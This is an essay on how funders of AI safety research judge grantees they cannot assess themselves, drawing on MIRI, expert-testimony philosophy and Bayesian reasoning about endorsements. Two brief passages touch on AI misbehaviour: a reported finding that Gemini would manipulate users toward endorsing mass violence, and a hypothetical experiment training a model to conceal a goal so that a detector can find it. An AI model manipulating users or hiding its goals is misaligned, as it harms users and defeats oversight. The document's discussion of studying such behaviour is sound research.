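# How funders judge AI safety research organisations when they cannot check the work themselves

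## Why can funders of AI safety research often not check the work themselves?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially ones more capable than today's, from doing serious harm. AI companies do part of this research. Non-profit institutes, university groups and independent researchers do much of the rest, and they depend on grants from foundations, private donors and governments. A *funder* is a person or body that decides which research gets money (a *grantmaker*, when the money belongs to someone else), and a *grantee* is whoever receives it. Many funders have never done research in the field, and those who have usually know only a small part of it. When a group of mathematicians asks for half a million dollars, funders often cannot tell from reading the work whether it is any good.

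Robert Wiblin described this difficulty from a donor's point of view in *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation* (Wiblin, 2016). He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many people there gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which worked at the time on *agent foundations*, a mathematical programme about how an idealised agent should reason and decide. Wiblin felt able to judge whether the safety of very capable AI was an important cause and whether MIRI's staff were generally competent and trustworthy, and he was satisfied on both counts. But he wrote that he was in a poor position to evaluate the quality of MIRI's past research or to tell whether its priorities were sensible. Giving was "partly an act of faith"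 for donors without the technical expertise.

He proposed a confidential survey of 10 to 20 people: current and former MIRI staff, people at related organisations, and researchers in mathematics and computer science with little connection to either. Two or three compilers would summarise the answers without revealing who wrote what. He estimated that this would take 100 to 300 hours of work, and said that boards which fund science face the same problem and rely on carefully chosen experts. Commenters on his post, including MIRI itself, raised most of the reasons why this is harder than it sounds.

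### Quality and impact

One of Wiblin's two gaps concerns *research quality*, which is whether the work is correct, new and well done. The other concerns *impact*, which is how much the work changes the risk from AI compared with what would have happened without it.

Research can be sound and still be useless. One of MIRI's targets in 2016 was an algorithm for reasoning under logical uncertainty, which means assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that the reasoner has not had time to prove or refute. Suppose a team finds such an algorithm and referees check every proof without finding a gap. The work would be of high quality, but it would have no impact if the people who build advanced AI never used it and nobody understood their systems any better because of it.

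Work can also be important while it is still rough. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Neuronpedia, which received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. Manifund is a platform for *regranting*, in which chosen individuals get a budget to make grants on a funder's behalf. Neuronpedia began as a game and became a set of open-source tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use these tools. A referee in 2023 would have found little science to assess. Manifund picked this grant out as a success while raising money for its next round, so the example is good evidence that such cases exist, but not of how common they are.

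A funder may therefore need both a mathematician to check the proofs and a strategist to judge whether the theorems matter, since one person may not be able to do both. The two judgements are also hard to separate in practice. In its reply, MIRI said that an outsider could judge its progress only after hearing why it had chosen its targets, because those reasons determine which mathematical shortcuts are acceptable.

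### What stands in the way

Much safety research is about systems that nobody has built, so the decisive test of a method is not yet available. A commenter under Wiblin's post pointed out that a charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria cases, change its methods and count again, but nobody can make a grant and look ahead to see whether the world ends.

Research on systems already in use is easier to follow. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI found Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A donor can see that something changed without being able to assess FAR.AI's methods.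 This too is a funder's account of its own grantee, and it does not show how much the change reduces the risk from later systems.

Where no such effect is in sight, a donor might hope to learn something from publications. MIRI's reply was sceptical. Its papers, it said, would look like "round pegs shoved into square holes" whether the institute was doing well or badly, because the research fitted no academic niche. The argument is one about probabilities. Let G be the claim that MIRI does good work and E the papers that a donor sees. Then

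odds on G after seeing E = odds on G before × P(E given G) / P(E given not-G).

If the papers look equally odd in both cases, the fraction equals 1, and a donor who starts at even odds stays there however many papers appear. The argument is convenient for an organisation with a thin academic record. Another commenter suggested that a sceptic would use it against MIRI, because academia normally does this vetting and MIRI has only weak ties to academia.

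People who know the field also disagree about which problems matter. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving, had three groups of evaluators assess the same pool of applications. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations for MIRI of $46,000 from one group, $1,561,000 from another and nothing from the third. These sums overstate the disagreement, because an algorithm produced them from the evaluators' estimates, two of the groups had special themes (freedom and fairness), and the group that recommended $46,000 included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI and may have had no say in that recommendation. But the same groups recommended $12,000, $1,002,000 and nothing for PIBBSS, a research organisation without that last complication, which suggests that they did disagree.

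Some work never reaches an outside reader. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private by default. EA Funds, which runs charitable funds for donors in the effective altruism movement, leaves a grant out of its public database when it and the grantee agree that the work needs privacy. There can be good reasons for privacy, such as a result that would also help someone build a dangerous system, but the donor has to take those reasons on trust too.

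Suitable judges are also scarce. One commenter guessed that the median computer science professor had never heard of MIRI's work, and that those who had would tend to be people who already liked the idea behind it. Another listed the *proxies* (observable signs used in place of quality or impact) that a lay donor could already check: several dozen conference papers, and citations that came mostly from MIRI and groups close to it. Wiblin wanted the survey's overseer to believe that AI risk was an important cause, since a disbeliever might use the job to discredit it. A critic answered that this would tilt the result towards MIRI from the start. Both have a point, and the field was too small to offer many people acceptable to both. A decade later, a reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* made a similar observation about grants, that many recipients would be friends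 and former colleagues of the people giving the money.

A funder can pay a capable outsider to learn the subject, but that takes a long time. In the summer of 2015, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also had experts review MIRI's papers in 2016, asked Daniel Dewey to evaluate MIRI's research agenda. By February 2016, after more than half a year of intermittent work, he had not finished. MIRI said that explaining the reasoning behind its priorities took a great deal of time, even with someone who understood the field as well as Dewey did.

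### A seller who knows more than the buyer

Funders and grantees face what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) who knows more about the work and whose interests can differ from the principal's. Before a grant, the funder cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones, and both have reason to describe their plans as promising. After the grant, the funder cannot easily see whether the researchers worked on the hard problem or an easier one that would look good in the next application. These problems can arise even when researchers are honest, because someone who has spent five years on an approach probably believes in it, and people who have stopped believing in it do not apply for funding to continue it.

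Buyers usually guard against poor work by inspecting it or paying for results. Both methods require them to recognise a good result, which they can never do for some goods, known as *credence goods*. For example, when a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, the driver still does not know whether the old part would have lasted another ten years. Safety research is a severe case. If advanced AI arrives and no catastrophe follows, a donor will not learn from that alone whether a particular grant helped, or whether the danger was ever as great as the grantee said.

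Unlike the mechanic, who knows whether the part was worn, a safety researcher may be as unsure as the donor whether the work will matter. In its reply, MIRI named a five-year target, "naturalized AIXI". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that stands outside the world it acts on, and the naturalised version would have to be part of that world. The reply's writer said they would lose confidence in the approach and change course without concrete progress over the next four years. In making this sensible commitment, MIRI also admitted that it did not yet know whether the work would matter. Better incentives can get grantees to disclose what they are keeping back, but that doesn't help when nobody has the information.

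### Who pays in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more than any other funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The British government funds research through its AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The project's partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and £5.6 million of its money comes from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has also begun to make grants. The foundation's figure below comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), whose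 compiler warns that many of its numbers are best guesses; the other figures come from the funders themselves.

| Funder | Money given or available | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 | Expects to pass $1 billion for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing in 2025 | Perhaps $250 million in 2026, by the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s estimate |
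| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million recommended in 2025, all causes | Survival and Flourishing Fund plans $20–40 million for 2026, including rounds on climate and animal welfare |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Has chosen its first 60 grantees |
| Manifund, regranting | $2 million in 2025, through 13 regrantors | Seeks $2–5 million for 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35 million since 2017, as EA Funds reports | Closing |
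| Transformative AI Fund | Seed grant of about $1 million | New fund from EA Funds |

About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money, or nearly $30 million, went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed as its managers were leaving, though they could have handed its name to their successors. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team using the old name would have had a reputation it had not earned. Donors to such a fund are also principals, with the fund managers as their agents, and they can check the managers little better than the managers can check the research.

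The largest sums may still be to come. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the AI company Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. Many employees have also become rich, though many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which counts AI safety among its favoured causes. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thinks the forecast could turn out far too low, but also that it may be far too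 high, because the rich have tended to give 1% or 1.5% a year, while Ransohoff's estimates assume something like 10%.

### Why more money makes judging harder

Funding can triple in a year, but the number of people able to judge research can't grow that fast. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Tsimerman holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so his mathematical ability could be established quickly, but the medal is little evidence of whether such an institute will reduce the risk from AI.

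Growth also brings in grantees with no track record. The British programme drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation. EA Funds wants its new fund to back people at the very start, and expects most of those grants to return little or nothing and a few successes to make up for the rest. That may well be the right policy, but the funder can learn almost nothing from a failed grant about whether the decision was bad, and with few successes to look back on, it learns slowly.

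Hiring more grantmakers may not solve this problem. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* expresses doubt that hours of evaluation are the main bottleneck. Full-time grantmakers spend little time near technical work, and without many years of prior experience they rarely know any area deeply enough to back an unfashionable idea with conviction. The Long-Term Future Fund therefore relied on people who did technical work for most of the week and made grants on the side. Manifund does something similar, and says that many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI laboratories. It now wants them to add some of their own new wealth to the budgets they hand out. These donors can follow the research better than almost any others, but many also hold shares in the companies whose systems the research is meant to make safe.

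## How can an outsider tell which experts to trust?

Funders who cannot judge a piece of research can still try to judge the people who did it. Philosophers call this the *novice/expert problem*, and later writers have mostly kept the form Goldman (2001) gave it in *Experts*. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions with it. At first the novice can see only who has a reputation for expertise, and some people have that reputation without the knowledge.

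The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople's trust in experts is blind, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman answered that they can have reasons of another kind. A patient who has no idea why a drug works may still have good grounds for thinking that the doctor knows. He listed five sources of such grounds:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
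- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who are able to judge the experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Suppose a funder can afford to support only one of two AI safety groups. One does interpretability research on today's models, and the other works on a mathematical theory of agents. Each says the other's approach will fail once AI systems become much more capable, and the funder has no idea who is right.

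### Following an argument and watching one

The funder could ask the two groups to debate. Goldman distinguishes two kinds of justification that a novice might get from this. With *direct* justification, the funder sees that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion. This is rarely possible, because many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot check them. If the theory group claims that no amount of testing can rule out a certain kind of misbehaviour, for example, the funder may understand the claim but not know whether to believe it.

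With *indirect* justification, the funder watches how each side responds to objections. Suppose the theory group answers every objection the interpretability group raises, but the interpretability group leaves several of the theory group's objections unanswered. The funder cannot evaluate the answers, but this pattern is some evidence that the theorists know more and are therefore more likely to be right.

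This kind of evidence also favours fluent speakers. Goldman suggested that a quick, smooth reply might show that the speaker has already thought about the point, but he called such signs problematic because a practised debater can produce them without the knowledge. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay well for it. Grantmaking is a market where they do. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

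A funder can remove the advantage of speed by collecting the objections in writing and giving both groups a few weeks to reply. The advantage of polish is harder to remove. Honest researchers will also sometimes have to answer "we don't know". This may often be the best answer available on questions about AI systems that nobody has built, but it looks like a weakness to a novice judging the exchange.

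### What an endorsement is worth

The funder could ask other experts about the two groups instead of listening to the groups themselves. Bayes' rule in its odds form, the formula for weighing MIRI's papers as evidence, also works for endorsements. An endorsement multiplies the odds that a group is good by the probability that a good group would receive it, divided by the probability that a group that is not good would receive it.

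Suppose a group has a 20% chance of being good, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An expert endorses 70% of good groups and 20% of other groups, so a good group is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 times as likely to be endorsed. One endorsement therefore raises the odds to 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it rises to 0.875 / 1.875, or about 47%.

If a second expert with the same habits assesses the group independently and also endorses it, that multiplies the odds by another 3.5, to about 3.06, and raises the probability to 75%. If the second expert only repeats the first one's opinion, the endorsement would have come whether or not the group was good. The odds are then multiplied by 1, and the probability stays at 47%, even if ten more experts repeat the same opinion.

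| What the funder learns | Latest answer multiplies the odds by | Chance that the group is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 20% |
| One expert endorses the group | 3.5 | 47% |
| A second, independent expert also endorses it | 3.5 | 75% |
| The second expert always copies the first | 1 | 47% |
| The second expert copies half the time, and endorses it | 1.42 | 55% |
| A second, independent expert declines to endorse it | 0.375 | 25% |

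A refusal from the expert who copies half the time would bring the chance down to 25%, the same as a refusal from a fully independent expert. This is because someone who copies can only disagree with the first expert after making a separate judgement. Dissent in a close-knit field can therefore deserve more weight than agreement from the same person.

Goldman put the condition for a second opinion to count in general terms. Call the experts X and Y. Y's endorsement adds something only if

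P(Y endorses, given that X does and the group is good) > P(Y endorses, given that X does and the group is not good).

When expert Y agrees with expert X about a research group, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have noticed had X been wrong. Y can meet this condition by testing the group's software without knowing X's opinion, or by reading X's report, looking for flaws that X missed and finding none. Y's accuracy alone does not show that the condition is met, because someone who copies X perfectly is right exactly as often as X. For the same reason, a few reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger number who take their views from one leader.

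It is difficult to find out whether experts formed their views independently. Goldman thought a novice cannot assume they did, because people who work in the same field have often picked up their views from the same third person. Levy points out that scientists are also right to depend on one another a great deal. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and telling healthy reliance from herd behaviour takes knowledge of the particular field. A funder can ask reviewers for their verdicts before they talk to one another. This stops them from copying each other, but two reviewers who had the same supervisor may still share views they learned from that supervisor.

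*The value of independence between experts* (Wright, 2024) separates two meanings of independence: thinking for oneself and having a different perspective. Two mathematicians who read the theory group's paper separately think for themselves, but both may fail to ask whether anyone could build the agent it describes. An engineer, who has a different perspective, might ask that first.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that an opinion can add evidence even when it depends on someone else's. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts, but warns of what economists call information cascades, in which people follow earlier deciders and set aside their own evidence. One way followers can add evidence is by choosing whom to follow. If an experienced researcher has watched several colleagues for years and now adopts the opinions of one of them, a funder who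 knows little about that colleague has learned something. But this is a single piece of evidence about the colleague, and the funder should not count it again each time the researcher agrees with the colleague about a particular grant.

Grantees also choose their own referees. If a group asks five independent experts and passes on one favourable answer, the funder learns only that at least one of the five said yes. With the same figures as before, this happens 99.8% of the time for good groups and 67% of the time for others, so the chance that the group is good rises from 20% to only 27%. The funder would do better to pick the experts itself and ask what else they have endorsed. An endorsement from someone who backs 70% of good groups and 60% of the rest raises the chance only from 20% to 23%.

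Funders seldom know these percentages. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi reads the empirical evidence as showing that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. If so, the fraction is close to 1 and endorsements are almost worthless as evidence. This is a much stronger reason to doubt experts who forecast whether a line of research will matter than to doubt a mathematician who reports a gap in a proof, because mathematical training equips people to find such gaps.

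### Credentials, interests and track record

Goldman regards credentials as another kind of agreement. Established researchers certify students who have mastered the methods they consider basic and accept the facts they consider settled. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore evidence of skill at machine learning. Nobody can similarly certify that someone knows how to make a far more capable system safe, because researchers have not settled how to do it. Long disputes also often have impressive people on both sides. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences who allied himself with the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Both of the funder's groups could probably find a professor to speak for them. How well prestige predicts good research is an empirical question.

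Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites work by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, which found that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of their more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap, but few readers would ignore the gap. A funder can ask who else pays a research group and whether its staff own shares in AI companies. The answers help the funder choose between two groups only if one has much more at stake than the other, and here both want the same grant.

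Goldman worried more about a bias that everyone in a field shares, since consulting more of its members will not reveal it. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. All AI safety groups benefit when funders believe that the danger is great and that research can reduce it. The funder will hear these claims from both groups and from most of the people who endorse them. The claims may be true, but agreement among people who benefit from them should count for less.

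Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Non-experts cannot tell now whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such questions right probably knows something, especially when there are so many possible answers that guessing would rarely work. The novice can then give some trust to the people whom this expert trains or recommends.

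The interpretability group can build a record like this. It might predict that switching off part of a network will stop a certain behaviour, and the funder can see whether it does. The theory group's main prediction is that current methods will fail on systems far more advanced than today's, which nobody can check until long after the grant is spent. A funder who relies on track records will therefore tend to favour research that makes short-term predictions, even if the other research matters more.

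Experts can also disagree about what counts as a success. Levy gives the example of COVID lockdowns, whose benefits and harms are so hard to weigh that specialists still dispute the overall effect. He argues that a clear track record soon ends a dispute, so the criterion rarely helps with disputes that have lasted: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now".

Levy makes the same complaint about all five sources. They do distinguish good experts from bad ones, but novices lack the knowledge to apply them to hard cases. In practice, people use them to extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which works well for those who started with good sources and badly for everyone else. He compares a novice who rules on a hard case to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field. Trespassers are usually unreliable, and the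 novice has even less training. Levy would rather philosophers gave up on the problem and looked for ways to improve the trust that people start with.

His argument is most convincing for the cases he discusses, in which members of the public face a long controversy and one side may be paying professionals to confuse them. Funders have more ways to judge experts. Goldman remarked that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to collect witnesses' track records, but a funder has months to do so, and can also hire reviewers, talk to former colleagues and start with a small grant. These all help, though a funder who hires reviewers must first decide which reviewers to trust.

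### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks when an outsider can escape this circle. In fields he calls *obvious*, anyone can recognise success. He would not understand an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but he trusts the profession and the licences it issues because planes rarely crash. In a *subtle* field, only an expert can tell good results from bad ones. Particle physics may be an example, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can see that reactors work. An outsider can therefore trust the engineers and, through them, the physicists. The philosopher Philip Kitcher named this *indirect calibration*.

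A *cognitive island* is a subtle field with no connection to any test that would show outsiders who the experts are. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and art, where a person with bad judgement will not recognise good advice. He also allows for near-islands, or "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but outsiders can hardly use them. High finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

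People outside AI safety can test some of what the field produces. Working code comes closest to an obvious result, because a funder can run it or find out whether engineers with no obligation to its developers keep using it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's tools, which is a case of indirect calibration, since these companies build systems that visibly work. This is evidence that the tools are useful to people who build AI, which is different from evidence that they make AI safer.

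Proofs give funders only a limited outside test. Nguyen lists number theory among the plausibly subtle fields and says that he could not tell a good proof in it from mechanically generated garbage. Mathematicians can, and they usually agree, including those with no interest in AI safety, so a funder can hire one. If the researchers write their proof in a suitable formal language, a computer program can check every step. Both methods establish that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit any AI system that people will build, which matters a great deal for research in agent foundations.

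A funder can have an experiment repeated but may still be unable to judge what the result shows about other models. Suppose an interpretability group trains a small model to conceal a goal, then shows that its detector can find the goal. The funder can pay a second team to repeat the work and check whether the results match. If they do, the detector works on that model. But researchers may still disagree about whether a model deliberately trained to conceal a goal resembles one that came to do so without anyone intending it, and the funder has no way to tell who is right.

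Outsiders can therefore check a good part of research quality but only a little of its impact. Even at best, it is hard to tell which AI safety work will reduce the risk from later systems.

### Choosing advisers who share one's mistakes

The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that nobody can make use of moral experts, because people who could identify one don't need the advice and people who need it can't identify one. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are somewhere in between. He describes an adviser whose arguments keep changing his mind and making his earlier opinions look naive, which he takes as a reason to think the adviser knows more than he does. A funder with a little background could find technical advisers in the same way. The funder must be able to tell a better argument from one that is only more persuasive, so fluency can mislead here too.

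Choosing advisers can also go wrong without any deception or laziness. Suppose a funder starts out wrongly convinced that only agent theory will matter. Advisers who share this conviction will seem the most perceptive. They will recommend theorists, who will get grants and gain standing, and the funder will consult those theorists about the next round. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. A funder who wrongly thinks agent theory is worthless will end up in the opposite echo chamber, and both funders will find that a growing number of respected people agree with them.

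The two funders also cannot settle the matter by appealing to the experts, since they disagree about who the experts are. Nguyen, following Sarah McGrath's work on moral expertise, thinks this problem has no solution on a true island. The same problem arose when Wiblin proposed a survey of MIRI and commenters could not agree on whether the person in charge had to believe that AI risk was important.

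A drastic remedy would be to stop selecting advisers and listen to everybody equally. Nguyen reports that when Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models, the simulated agents moved towards true beliefs only if the more confident agents were also more often correct. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread. Funders should not count on confident applicants being correct more often, because all applicants have an incentive to sound confident.

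A more modest approach follows from another of Nguyen's examples. He trusts a friend's judgement on a matter where his own is poor, because the friend has shown good judgement on matters that Nguyen can judge. A funder could likewise test advisers on questions with checkable answers, such as whether an experiment will replicate, and then give some weight to their views on questions that can't be checked. This works to the extent that advisers who do well on the first kind of question also do well on the second, and they may not. For example, someone who is excellent at finding errors in proofs could have no talent for predicting which theorems will matter.

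## What do reputation and the record of the staff tell a funder?

Some large funders rely on particular people as a matter of policy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained why in *Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky, 2017). At the time, he and Cari Tuna approved the foundation's grants, many of them in fields they did not know well. He set out three ways for such a funder to delegate, using the example of a grant for research into new malaria treatments. A *program officer*, a member of staff who looks for grants and recommends them, brings the grant to the funder.

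- In *project-based* giving, the officer explains the research and the funder decides whether it is likely to work.
- In *people-based* giving, the funder trusts the officer and pays for the research without knowing its details.
- In *process-based* giving, the funder sets criteria in advance, reviewers score each proposal, and a fixed rule turns the scores into decisions.

Karnofsky's main objection to judging projects was that the funder knows less than the officer, who knows less than the applicant. Officers then tend to recommend grants they can easily defend, which may not be the ones they think best. Formal processes bring in more expertise, but applicants learn to write for the criteria, and averaging many opinions leaves little room for unusual ideas. He thought such processes could be excellent for funders who mainly want to avoid risk, such as governments. Open Philanthropy wanted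 *hits*, rare successes large enough to make up for many failures, so he preferred to find people who would decide as he and Tuna would with more expertise, context and time. Officers could look for grantees in the same way.

When a funder relies on one person's judgment, all its grants depend on having chosen the right person. Suppose a funder makes ten grants. If it judges each project separately and is wrong 30% of the time, it can expect three bad grants on average, and the chance that all ten are bad is about 6 in a million. If it instead leaves the decisions to an officer who has an 80% chance of being right about all of them and a 20% chance of being wrong about all of them, it can expect only two bad grants on average, but the chance that all ten are bad is one in five.

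Real officers are less uniform than this, but one person's grants tend to share that person's mistakes. A funder that cares only about average results should still prefer the officer in this example. But it may be slow to discover a bad choice, because it hears about the grants mainly from the person who recommended them.

Karnofsky knew of no quick and reliable way to evaluate people, and recruiting at Open Philanthropy had mostly convinced him that the only good way was to work with them for a long time. He also worried that trusted people might favour their friends, and that a funder who backed the most impressive people would end up funding fields that were already popular.

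As a safeguard, Open Philanthropy experimented with a 50/40/10 rule. If an officer had $10 million to spend, Karnofsky and Tuna wanted to understand at least $5 million of the grants fairly well and be excited about them. For another $4 million, they wanted to see how someone with more context might be very excited about the grants. The officer could spend the last $1 million on grants the two saw no case for at all, as long as any harm would be manageable. This works as a *spot-check*, in which a funder examines part of someone's work closely in order to judge the whole. But the part is not a random sample, because funders will best understand the grants that are easiest to explain. An officer could choose those grants well and the others badly.

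The foundation still largely works this way under its new name. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* says that one of the foundation's most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results, but it gives only examples, not figures. In 2017 the foundation began to support the laboratory of David Baker, who was already a leader in protein design and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Baker's record was good evidence that he could do excellent science, but it could not settle whether his plan to use machine learning, which was then unproven, would work. Traditional funders could see the same record, and he had struggled to get sustained support from them for that plan.

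### References, interviews and earlier work

AI safety funders often have to judge people who have no record in the field. A physicist once asked a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund how the fund would assess such an applicant. The manager did not expect newcomers to have done AI safety research. For people with doctorates in other technical subjects, the manager generally considered whether their work was impressive by the standards of their own field, their academic credentials and what their references said. The manager also gave a lot of weight to whether the proposal made sense and to a conversation with the applicant.

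An applicant's work in their own field is useful evidence because other experts in that field can judge it. Physicists broadly agree on what good physics is, so a funder can get a reliable opinion on a physicist's papers, though not on whether the physicist will choose a useful problem in AI safety.

The value of a reference depends on who gives it. The manager had turned down projects that needed exceptional execution when the applicant had no record in the area and no referee the manager trusted to be *calibrated*, meaning that the referee's praise matches people's actual ability. A funder can learn whether a referee is calibrated only by seeing how well the people that referee has praised go on to perform. References are therefore most useful for applicants who know the same people as the funder, and a capable researcher outside that circle may have nobody suitable to ask.

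In an interview, a funder can ask why an applicant chose one method over another and see whether the answer makes sense. Judging the answer requires some knowledge of the subject, and a funder without it may reward fluency instead. If Karnofsky is right that judging people well takes an extended period of working with them, an hour-long interview is a poor substitute.

Some funders say openly that they cannot judge the research they fund. In 2024 a Manifund regrantor who also worked at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields move into AI safety. He wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that its speculative basic research might matter if the problem turned out to be harder than he expected. He did not really know how to evaluate such research, so he preferred to defer to experts and thought PIBBSS could provide the expertise.

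His evidence was mostly about people. He named three researchers whose work PIBBSS had supported, on subjects as different as interpretability and the legal liability of AI companies. He respected its operations director and had thought highly of its former research director. But he did not know the current research director well, and he had not examined how PIBBSS selected its researchers. He was also deferring to PIBBSS, which would receive his money. It may know better than anyone which of its projects are promising, but it can hardly be neutral about whether the programme deserves support. He limited his risk by giving only the minimum the project had asked for, which left other donors time to consider it.

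### From sound reasoning to sound research

One supporter of MIRI, who had recommended donating to it for several years, trusted it for a different reason. He did not understand its technical research, but he had read much of its writing on philosophy and the danger from AI. He found that writing coherent and sensible, and thought MIRI had been surprisingly successful in recognising the danger. He therefore expected the work he understood less well to be sensible too.

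As when a funder tests advisers on checkable questions, the strength of this inference depends on the correlation between the two skills. Suppose both follow a bell curve, and measure each person's distance from the average in standard deviations. Then

expected skill at research = correlation × skill at general reasoning.

Someone who reasons better than about 98% of their peers is 2 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between general reasoning and research skill is 0.3, that person's expected research skill is only 0.6 standard deviations above the average. They have a 74% chance of being better than average at research, but only a 7% chance of being as exceptional at it as they are at general reasoning. With a correlation of 0.8, the 7% would rise to 25%. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI safety researchers. A funder should not assume it is close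 to 1, because choosing an important problem early is quite different from proving theorems about it.

The supporter also had to judge the general reasoning himself, and he may have counted agreement with his own views as part of the evidence of good judgement.

He was later able to judge part of the work himself. MIRI's papers had mostly confused him, but then MIRI published *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays about agents that are part of the world they act on. For the first time he felt that he understood what guided the research, and it made sense to him. This was evidence that MIRI had a coherent reason for its choice of problems, but he still had to trust that its results were correct and would help someone build a safer system.

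He also suggested a limit to such trust. Researchers may spend years on ideas they cannot justify to outsiders, but they should eventually produce something others can build on, and he guessed that this should take no more than about five years. A lay donor could apply this limit without following the research, by asking whether people outside the group had begun to use its results.

### What a famous name does to a reviewer

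Reputation also affects the experts a funder asks for advice. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a finance manuscript by Vernon L. Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who worked at the same university. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript. For the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so a famous name could not influence who agreed. The reviewers then received the manuscript with Inoua's name, Smith's name or no name.

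| | Inoua named | No author named | Smith named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 101 | 110 | 102 |
| Recommended rejection | 65% | 48% | 23% |
| Recommended acceptance or a minor revision | 10% | 24% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also had a higher opinion of the evidence for the conclusions, and even of the figures and tables, which were identical in every version.

A reviewer might reasonably give a Nobel laureate the benefit of the doubt when a passage is unclear, because a laureate is less likely to have made a basic mistake. But a funder who already knows about the prize would then count it twice. The funder can avoid this by asking reviewers to judge the paper without the author's name, and deciding separately how much weight to give the author's record.

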